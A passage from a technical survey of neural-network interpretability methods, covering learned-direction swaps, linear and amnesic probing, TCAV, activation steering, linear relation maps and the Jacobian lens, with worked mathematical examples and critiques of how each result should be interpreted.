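In the table, swapping the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, although the whole vector includes that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how this can happen. Suppose an activation changes by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ between two inputs, and the gradient of the output is $w = (1, 1)$. To first order, swapping the whole activation changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta = 1$, while swapping only along a unit vector $d$ changes it by

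$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

If $d$ lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, swapping along $d$ has an effect of 1.207. Swapping along the direction at right angles to $d$ has an effect of −0.207, and the two add up to 1, the effect of swapping the whole activation. The effect along $d$ can exceed the total because the rest of the swap would have moved the output back. In this example, swapping only along $d$ moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the input never changes that coordinate. If the gradient were $(0, 1)$ instead, swapping the whole activation would have no effect, but swapping along the new halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5, which resembles the dormant pathway.

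DAS usually trains its direction to raise the probability of the desired answer, so it tends to find directions like $d$. To measure how much this matters, the paper compares learned directions with whole-state swaps in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the last state before the output, swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. The typical effect of DAS there was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When the researchers instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, its typical effect was within 3% of that target.

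The researchers found the same pattern inside six smaller models. Swapping only the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In a film review, for example, swapping the whole state at one verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the input, while swapping the learned direction produced 86%. When the researchers held all later attention patterns at their original values, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9%. Most of its effect had come from raising later positions' attention to the verb above its level in either review. Over all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the amount by which the learned direction's effect exceeded the whole state's.

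The paper therefore recommends three checks for any learned direction:

- Measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same location, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger result as the reference.
- Report the learned effect as a multiple of that reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
- If the whole state has no clear effect but the learned direction does, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

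It also recommends repeating the swap with attention held fixed, to see whether the effect depends on changes in attention. These checks take only a few forward passes per pair of inputs.

A direction can be correct even if its effect exceeds that of swapping the whole state. Makelov and colleagues' residual stream direction does this, yet it closely matches the gradient and the right heads write to it. A direction that matches the whole-state effect may still carry more than one piece of information, because a whole-state swap transfers everything that differs between the two inputs. If they differ in both number and tense, the swap changes both. Testing for one piece of information requires input pairs that differ only in that respect, or a separate measurement of what else the swap changed.

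## Concept directions: readable, sensitive and effective

Distributed alignment search needs many replacement runs to learn a direction. Researchers more often find a direction for a concept, such as past tense or refusal, without intervening on the network. They collect activations from texts that contain the concept and from texts that don't, then look for a direction that separates the two groups. The concept can be decoded along any direction that separates them well, but the output may not be sensitive to that direction, and the network may not use it.

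### Linear probes and differences of means

The simplest method takes the average activation with the concept, $\mu_+$, subtracts the average without it, $\mu_0$, and rescales the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_0 \rVert}.$$

A linear probe instead learns weights $w$ that make $w \cdot h$ high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Its direction is $w / \lVert w \rVert$.

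The difference of means and a probe can give very different directions. Let the activation be $h = (c + n,\, n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and $n$ is noise unrelated to the concept. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, because only the first unit's average depends on the concept. A probe does better by subtracting the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves $h_1 - h_2 = c$. Its direction is therefore $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$.

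Now suppose the later layers compute $y = h_1 + h_2 = c + 2n$. The output depends on the concept, and its derivative along the difference of means is 1. Its derivative along the probe's direction is 0, because raising $h_1$ and lowering $h_2$ by the same amount leaves $y$ unchanged. A network can therefore use a concept even though its output is insensitive to the direction of a perfect probe for that concept.

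### Decodable information that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task where a property could not help, then probed for that property. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In one version, the researchers kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense gave no clue to the answer.

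A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of unrestricted data and 50% for guessing. Results were similar for other architectures and for probes that predicted whether the subject or object was singular.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When one network started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, the restricted and unrestricted networks gave similar results.

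The restriction on tense relied on automatic labels, so the data probably included a few present-tense sentences. A second experiment avoids this problem. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the task was to say whether both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. The researchers conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a network can't use information that its activations lack. However, information that a linear probe fails to detect may still be present in a nonlinear form.

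### Removing the property

Amnesic probing adds an intervention to the probe. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions the classifier relies on. For a single direction $v$, this changes $h$ to $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$.
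3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Give the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how far its accuracy falls.

Any damage to an activation may reduce accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions reduces accuracy as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

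A probe predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59.3% for guessing. Removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Coarse part of speech was also easy to decode, at 92.3%, but removing it reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across all six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero ($p = 0.87$). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the contrast between individual properties is better evidence.

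The result for phrase boundaries is also narrow. It comes from the last layer, in a version of the task where BERT could see the word it was predicting and so started at 94% accuracy. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Removing this information from some middle layers also lowered accuracy. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries only when the word is hidden, or use them before the last layer.

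The size of the drop depends heavily on the removal method. The original procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations to erase the grammatical relations between words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest. LEACE removes all linear information about the property while distorting the activations less than the original method. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after removal, compared with 94.1% before.

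| Property | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. The precise methods show that these properties matter, but much less than the original drops suggest. Their estimates also differ. Removing grammatical relations causes a drop of 15 points with one method and 7 with the other.

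Linear methods don't remove information that is present only nonlinearly, and they may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. Elazar and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as straightforwardly causal.

### TCAV

Amnesic probing runs part of the network again on altered activations. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, uses a derivative instead. To measure how stripes affect an image classifier's "zebra" output, it works as follows:

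1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra image $x$, compute the derivative of the zebra logit along that vector, $S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$, where $h(x)$ is the activation and $g$ computes the logit from it.
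4. Report the fraction of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Any two sets of images give a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

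They also checked the scores against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with written captions, varying how often the captions were right. A network that relies on the picture should stay accurate when the caption is missing. For cucumbers, the score for the picture rose with accuracy on uncaptioned pictures, and for cabs both were high. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time.

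The score counts how often the derivative is positive and ignores its size. A derivative of 0.001 on every zebra gives a score of 1, while a derivative of 10 on 40% of the zebras and −0.01 on the rest gives 0.4. The t-test doesn't help, because it measures whether the score is consistent, not how large the effect is. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that tiny changes in the concept vector can flip the sign of a derivative whose true value is near zero, and that collecting more images doesn't solve the problem. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of the derivative, so that a value near zero counts as about one half.

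This makes the score more stable, but it still measures sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues present TCAV as a test of whether a model uses a concept to make its prediction. An experiment in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) shows why sensitivity to a concept doesn't establish that the model uses it. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, also worked on the CaCE paper.

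Their images each contained one bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour anyway. When the researchers recoloured the bars to check this, the predictions stayed the same, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the method went wrong because colour and orientation were correlated. If the vector for "green" came from images in which green bars were mostly vertical, it could easily point partly towards "vertical". Suppose one unit carries orientation, another carries colour, and the logit for "vertical" equals the first unit. A concept vector of $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives a derivative of 0.6 on every image and a score of 1, although colour has no effect. The derivative is correct for that vector, but the vector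 represents orientation as well as colour. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this entanglement and recommends comparing the vectors of related concepts to detect it.

### Steering with a direction

Researchers can test a direction more directly by steering. They add a multiple of the direction $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model generates text, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, and check whether the concept appears more often in the output.

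Good detection does not guarantee good steering. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, both a linear probe and the difference of means could separate the two groups perfectly. But when the researchers added the difference of means during generation to make the model decline to answer questions about invented things, it declined less often and made up more answers.

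A second direction worked better. It was the average of the unembedding matrix's rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. This direction also separated real from invented things almost perfectly, but it was nearly at right angles to the difference of means (a cosine of 0.11). Many directions can therefore separate the same two groups and have different effects on the output.

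### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) break the first-order effect of steering into three factors. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens associated with that concept. This total is $r^\top p$, where $p$ is the vector of the model's next-token probabilities and $r$ is a vector with 1 for each associated token and 0 for every other.

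Adding a small vector $v$ to the activation changes the logits by about $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. The softmax turns this into a change in the probabilities of about $FJv$, with $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$. Adding up the change over the concept's tokens gives $r^\top F J v$. This is the covariance between $r$ and $Jv$ across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Since a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation,

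$$r^\top \Delta p \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

Capacity measures how much the direction changes the output in any respect. Responsiveness depends only on the concept's current probability $q$, since $\sigma_p(r) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. It is highest at $q = 0.5$ and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment measures whether the direction raises the logits of the concept's tokens relative to those of other tokens.

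Suppose the only possible next tokens are "green", "blue" and "the", with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the concept is "green". If a direction raises the logits of "green" and "blue" by 1 per unit and does not change the logit of "the", its capacity is 0.5, the responsiveness is 0.4 and the alignment is 0.5. The probability of "green" therefore rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ per unit.

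Now suppose the direction raises the logit of "blue" by 3 instead of 1. Its capacity increases to 1.3, but its alignment falls to about −0.04. The probability of "green" falls at a rate of 0.02 because the direction raises the logit for "blue" more than the logit for "green". TCAV counts only whether the derivative of a single logit is positive, so it can count a direction as positive even when the probability falls.

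### Measurements in four models

Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each: Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Another language model wrote sentences that expressed each concept, along with neutral sentences. They used these sentences to compute differences of means and fit linear probes at five depths in each model.

Capacity was concentrated in few directions. The squared capacity of $v$ is $v^\top G v$, where $G = J^\top F J$, so the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ show how sensitivity is spread over directions. The effective number of directions is

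$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $k$ if $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Its median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, or about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. It was lower in early layers and higher in late ones.

Shafran and Geva conclude that only a small subspace affects the output, but this measure doesn't support such a strong claim. If one eigenvalue were 10 and a thousand others were 0.01, the effective number would be 4, but half of the total sensitivity would lie outside the leading direction. They also compared predicted and actual changes in the output distribution for random directions at many strengths. The predictions closely matched the actual changes, and directions with low capacity had little effect.

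While the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability from steering went to tokens already in the most likely 2.5%. This was equally true of random directions, so the limit on which tokens steering could promote comes mainly from the context, not the choice of direction.

The best direction for promoting a concept also differed between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another context had less than 10% of the local best direction's alignment in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

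In one example, the researchers used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and computed the effect of adding a direction for "green" at each position. Capacity was highest at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The predicted effect on the probability of "green" was 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the last position.

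In the main test, Shafran and Geva took 16,000 passages of web text, added each concept's difference of means at one of the last eight positions, and measured the change in the probability of the concept's tokens. They compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. The effect was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely. When all three were low, steering had almost no effect.

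These results show that a first-order calculation can separate contexts where steering works from those where it fails. The percentages compare extremes, so they don't describe typical cases. The result for responsiveness also depends partly on the units. If steering raises a concept's probability from 0.001% to 0.01%, the concept becomes ten times as likely, but its probability rises by only 0.009 percentage points.

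The choice of tokens adds some noise. A token counted as expressing a concept if it appeared in that concept's sentences but in none of the neutral ones. There were only a few hundred neutral sentences, so many ordinary words probably met this condition by chance.

A separate test used the token lists only to predict where steering would work best. A language model scored the resulting text on whether it expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. Steering only at the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect beat steering at random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, with an average improvement of 44%.

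### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

Shafran and Geva also used capacity to build probes that steer better. For each concept and layer, they averaged $G$ over many contexts, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, and trained a linear probe that could use only those directions. These "causal probes" had a median detection accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. The causal probes' steering scores, which combined concept expression and fluency, were higher than those of ordinary probes by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

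The ordinary probes evidently put much of their weight on directions that help detect the concept but hardly affect the output, as in the example with $h_1 - h_2$. The causal probes often did no better than a difference of means, which needs no Jacobian. Still, their success shows that contexts share some sensitive directions, even though the best direction for a concept varies so much from one context to another.

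A model's sensitivity to a direction varies with context, so a claim about that sensitivity is incomplete unless it specifies the context. For example, a direction for "green" can strongly promote the word in one sentence, suppress it in another, and have no effect in a third where "green" has almost no chance of coming next. An average over contexts would not describe the effect in any of these sentences.

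### Steering by the researcher and steering by the model

Successful steering shows that the output responds to what a researcher adds, but not that the model varies the same direction to control its own behaviour. In the earlier network $y = x + 100h$, adding 0.1 to $h$ raises the output by 10, so a researcher can steer the network precisely with $h$. But without intervention $h$ is always 1, so the network never uses it to distinguish inputs.

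Causal probes leave the same gap. They are trained to detect a concept using only directions to which the output is sensitive, so the resulting direction can be expected to detect the concept well and have some effect on the output. As with learned subspaces, one part of the direction could carry the information while another part produces the effect.

Galeone and colleagues studied a Gemma model that always put JSON, a format for structured data, inside a code block unless told not to. They took the unembedding row for an opening brace, subtracted the row for the code-block marker, and added the result in layers 20 to 25. This removed the code blocks from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. But adding this direction raises the brace's logit relative to the marker's almost by construction, so its success is weak evidence of how the model normally chooses a format.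 A direction computed from the model's activations with and without code blocks was nearly at right angles to it.

Another of their experiments is more informative about the model's own computation. They copied whole activations from runs that produced plain JSON into runs that would have produced a code block, and the code block disappeared in all ten cases. The model had produced these activations itself, so later layers do respond to differences that arise in normal runs. The experiment does not identify which direction within the activations was responsible.

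Failure to steer is weak evidence too. The model may use a concept in ways that a fixed direction captures badly, or the concept's tokens may be too unlikely in that context for a small push to change the output. For the questions about invented places, a better test would use a matched pair, such as a question about the capital of Norlandia and one about the capital of Norway. For each question, the test would replace only the activation's component along the proposed direction, using its value from the other question. This would keep that component within its normal range. If the model then became more likely to answer about Norlandia and less likely to answer about Norway, that would be much better evidence that it uses the direction to determine whether it answers.

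## Jacobians used as linear maps, including the Jacobian lens

The scores in the earlier sections reduce a Jacobian to one number for each component, token or direction. The full matrix can also replace part of the network. If the later layers compute $f(h)$ from an activation $h$, their first-order approximation around a reference point $h_0$ takes one matrix multiplication and one addition. Researchers use these approximations to predict a model's answer from a middle layer or to translate an activation into words. They usually apply them to activations far from $h_0$, where accuracy is not guaranteed.

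### From a subject to its attribute

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built a map of this kind for each of 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, where a language model should continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the residual stream vector at the last token of the musician's name, at a middle layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. They computed the Jacobian of $F$ for eight musicians and averaged the results to get a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$. They then predicted $F(s)$ for a new musician as $\beta W s + b$, where $\beta$ is a scalar.

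The factor $\beta$ is there because $W$ alone underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to normalisation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a form of the map that shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[F(s_i) + \beta J_i\,(s - s_i)\big].$$

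The average of the $F(s_i)$ is the same for every subject. If $\beta$ is too small, this average dominates and the map gives nearly every subject the same instrument.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using facts it gets right. They measured a map's faithfulness by how often its top token matched the model's on new subjects. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations, and the maps did better than linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. But no linear method exceeded 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. GPT-J evidently retrieves some facts almost linearly, but no single matrix describes how it retrieves others.

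A map can be faithful without depending much on the subject. For example, when Rohweder and colleagues asked a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, which university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. They also computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a name in place of the braces, and measured how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answers about each relation. This ranking correlated at 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations, though the prompt mentions none of them. A linear map's success therefore seems to depend largely on how prominently the subject's vector already carries the answer. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds that, for some grammatical relations, the matrix works nearly as well without the constant.

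The same matrix can be run backwards to edit a fact. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took the final vector $o'$ of a guitarist and the original vector $o$, and added

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

to the subject's vector, where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse. For the relations they show in detail, this changed the answer about as often as copying in the guitarist's whole subject vector. It also worked better than inserting the vector for "guitar" itself, so the edit did more than write the answer into the subject's position.

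These edits are interventions, but they are a weaker test of the map than they seem. For almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answer, so an edit can work even where the map describes the computation badly. The edit is also computed from the derivative of the output it is meant to change, so its success doesn't show that the vectors of trumpeters and guitarists normally differ along the edit's direction. The same limit applied to the direction for an opening brace in the previous section.

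Another experiment showed that a true answer can be decoded from a vector even when the model outputs a false one. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", until GPT-J almost always completed it with the false answer. They then applied the map for capitals to the vector for "England". Across 11,891 prompts of this type, the map's top token was the true answer 54% of the time, compared with 2% for the model.

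### Linear maps that reproduce the output

The maps for relations only approximate the model's output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs matrices that reproduce it almost perfectly for one input. The method runs the model once and then treats its nonlinear parts as constants: the attention weights, the denominators in normalisation, and one factor in each activation function. What remains is linear in the token vectors $x_i$, so the final vector is

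$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i.$$

The superscript distinguishes these frozen matrices from the true Jacobians. In tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the frozen matrices reproduced the output with an error of about one millionth of the spread of its entries. The true Jacobians did not reproduce the output.

The Swish activation function, which many models use, shows why the two differ. It is defined as $\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the attention example. At $x = 2$, $\sigma$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing $\sigma$ gives a slope of 0.88, which multiplied by 2 returns the output exactly. The true derivative is 1.09, because raising $x$ also raises $\sigma$, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. If $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the true derivative predicts, while the frozen slope predicts 0.088. The frozen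 slope is therefore suited to dividing up the current output, but predicting the effect of a small intervention requires the true derivative. Golden notes that the frozen matrices are accurate only at the input used to compute them, not at nearby inputs.

Many other sets of matrices would also reproduce the output exactly at one input. For example, using $y x_1^\top / (x_1^\top x_1)$ for the first token and zero matrices for all the others does so, but attributes the whole output to the first token. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their leading directions corresponded to words about bridges and the Golden Gate. However, because the attention weights are frozen, the matrices omit any effect a token's representation has by attracting attention.

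Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using the same idea to show how a model's internal features influence one another and the output on one prompt. They train a substitute for the MLP blocks, made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and each contribution is an activation multiplied by a derivative in the frozen model. This modified model gives exactly the original output, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Showing that a graph describes the original model therefore requires interventions on that model.

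### The Jacobian lens

A frozen map applies to one input, and a relation map to one type of fact. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses one matrix per layer for every text. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ran a model on about a thousand prompts and averaged the Jacobians:

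$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; t,\; t' \geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $t$ is the position of an activation at layer $\ell$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The matrix therefore describes how a small change in the activation affects the model's final vectors from that position onwards, on average. To read an activation $h$, the lens applies this matrix and then the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

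$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the highest-ranked ones as words the model is poised to output, whether or not it does.

The lens needs full Jacobians, so computing it from a thousand prompts takes four million backward passes in a model with 4,000 residual stream dimensions. Researchers need to do this only once per model, and much less data may be enough. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Nanda says that ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to work well.

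Each token $w$ has its own direction at each layer. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, show that the ranking depends only on the dot products

$$d_\ell(w) \cdot h, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\, \Gamma\, u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and $\Gamma$ contains fixed scaling factors from the final normalisation. Apart from the rest of that normalisation, $d_\ell(w)$ is the average gradient of the token's logit. The J-lens score is therefore a form of gradient times input, in which the activation comes from the text under study and the gradient is an average over other texts. If "France" ranks high, the activation contains something that tends to promote "France" elsewhere. The derivative in the present text could still be zero.

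Like other versions of gradient times input, the score measures the activation from a baseline of zero, so a component that is the same in every text contributes to every readout, like the constant unit in $y = x + 100h$. Reading the difference between two activations can remove this component. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared closely matched prompts with and without some kind of uncertainty. When the prompts differed in ambiguity, the lens returned words such as "ambiguous", although the prompts did not name the concept.

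Rohweder and colleagues subtract the activations of similar subjects, which changes the readout for "Russia" from general associations such as "Europe" to distinctive ones such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". The result depends on which subject is subtracted, just as integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline. For a French person, subtracting the activation for a Spanish person promotes "French", while subtracting the activation for another French person demotes it.

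The J-space is the set of activations that equal a sum of a few token directions with positive weights. The number of directions must be small because a model may have 100,000 tokens and only 4,000 dimensions, so unrestricted combinations could produce almost any activation. Nanda regards the J-space as an approximation to a "working memory" in which the model keeps intermediate results, and expects it to miss concepts that have no token of their own.

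*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the readouts were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were noisy in earlier layers and converged on the model's output in later ones.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens adapts the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. This works if the middle layer represents words in the same directions as the last layer does.

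Suppose the last layer represents "red" by the first of two coordinates and "blue" by the second, while a middle layer uses them the other way round and the layers between swap them. An activation of $(0, 1)$ in the middle layer then stands for "red", but the logit lens returns "blue". The Jacobian of the later layers is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the J-lens converts the activation to $(1, 0)$ and returns "red". In real models the mismatch can be severe. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

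The tuned lens uses training to correct for the mismatch. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) fit a matrix and a constant for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was more predictive and less biased than the logit lens. But because it is trained to predict the output, it can return information that the activation doesn't yet represent. If later layers usually turn "France" into "Paris", the tuned lens can learn to return "Paris" from an activation that so far represents only "France".

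Nanda argues that derivatives work better than regression because they leave out related concepts that later layers have yet to compute. Regression finds the best guess about the final layer when a concept such as basketball is present, so it includes those related concepts. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in the concept, too small to make later layers compute them.

For example, let $h$ be the strength of a concept, equal to 1 in 1% of texts and 0 in the rest, and suppose later layers compute a related concept as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 0.5)$. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5, so regression gives the related concept half strength whenever the first is present. The derivative is 1 in 1% of texts and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.01, and the J-lens gives the related concept almost no strength. The methods differ because the ReLU is off in most texts. If later layers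 computed the related concept as $0.5h$, both methods would give it half strength.

### When the average derivative is a regression slope

The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, apply a result of the statistician Charles Stein to the J-lens. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution and $f$ is reasonably smooth, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),\, h\big)\, \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

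The right side is the slope of the least-squares fit, so averaging derivatives and running a regression give the same matrix. The proof uses integration by parts to turn the average derivative of $f$ into an average of $f$ multiplied by the gradient of the log-density. For a Gaussian, that gradient is proportional to the deviation from the mean, so the average becomes a covariance. In the example with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 0.5)$, if $h$ followed a standard Gaussian instead of being mostly zero, both methods would give a slope of 0.31.

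This complicates the common description of the J-lens as causal and regression as merely correlational. Where the two matrices are equal, the J-lens returns the same associated concepts as the regression. Any advantage the J-lens has over regression must come from real activations departing from the theorem's conditions.

Activations can be far from Gaussian, as they are for a concept that appears in few texts. Yan and colleagues found that the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from nonlinearity both shrank towards the last layer in Qwen3-8B. This may explain why the J-lens does badly in early layers. Their estimate of the total error is harder to interpret, because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the matrix, and these have different units.

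A transformer's output also depends on activations at other positions, which Yan and colleagues' derivation leaves out by treating the expected output as a function of one activation alone. For example, let $y = h_1 + 3h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are standard Gaussian activations at two positions in the same layer, with a correlation of 0.5. Regressing $y$ on $h_1$ alone gives a slope of $1 + 3 \cdot 0.5 = 2.5$. The derivative with respect to $h_1$ is 1, because intervening on $h_1$ leaves $h_2$ unchanged. The two slopes differ even though the activations are Gaussian and the function is linear.

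The J-lens keeps a causal element that regression lacks, because it excludes effects that belong to correlated activations elsewhere in the text. The theorem also concerns regression on the final vector, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the model's predicted probabilities. The two lenses are therefore not identical even when the theorem applies.

### What averaging keeps and loses

Averaging keeps effects that have the same direction in most contexts and cancels those that change sign, as in the earlier example where derivatives of +2 and −2 average to zero. Much may cancel, since Shafran and Geva found that the best directions for promoting one concept in two contexts were usually far from parallel. A token's J-lens direction represents only what its effects have in common across contexts, so it suits a general dictionary of directions better than an account of one text.

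The contexts also count unequally, because a large matrix changes an average more than a small one. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions as

$$E_\ell(t, t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right\rVert^2,$$

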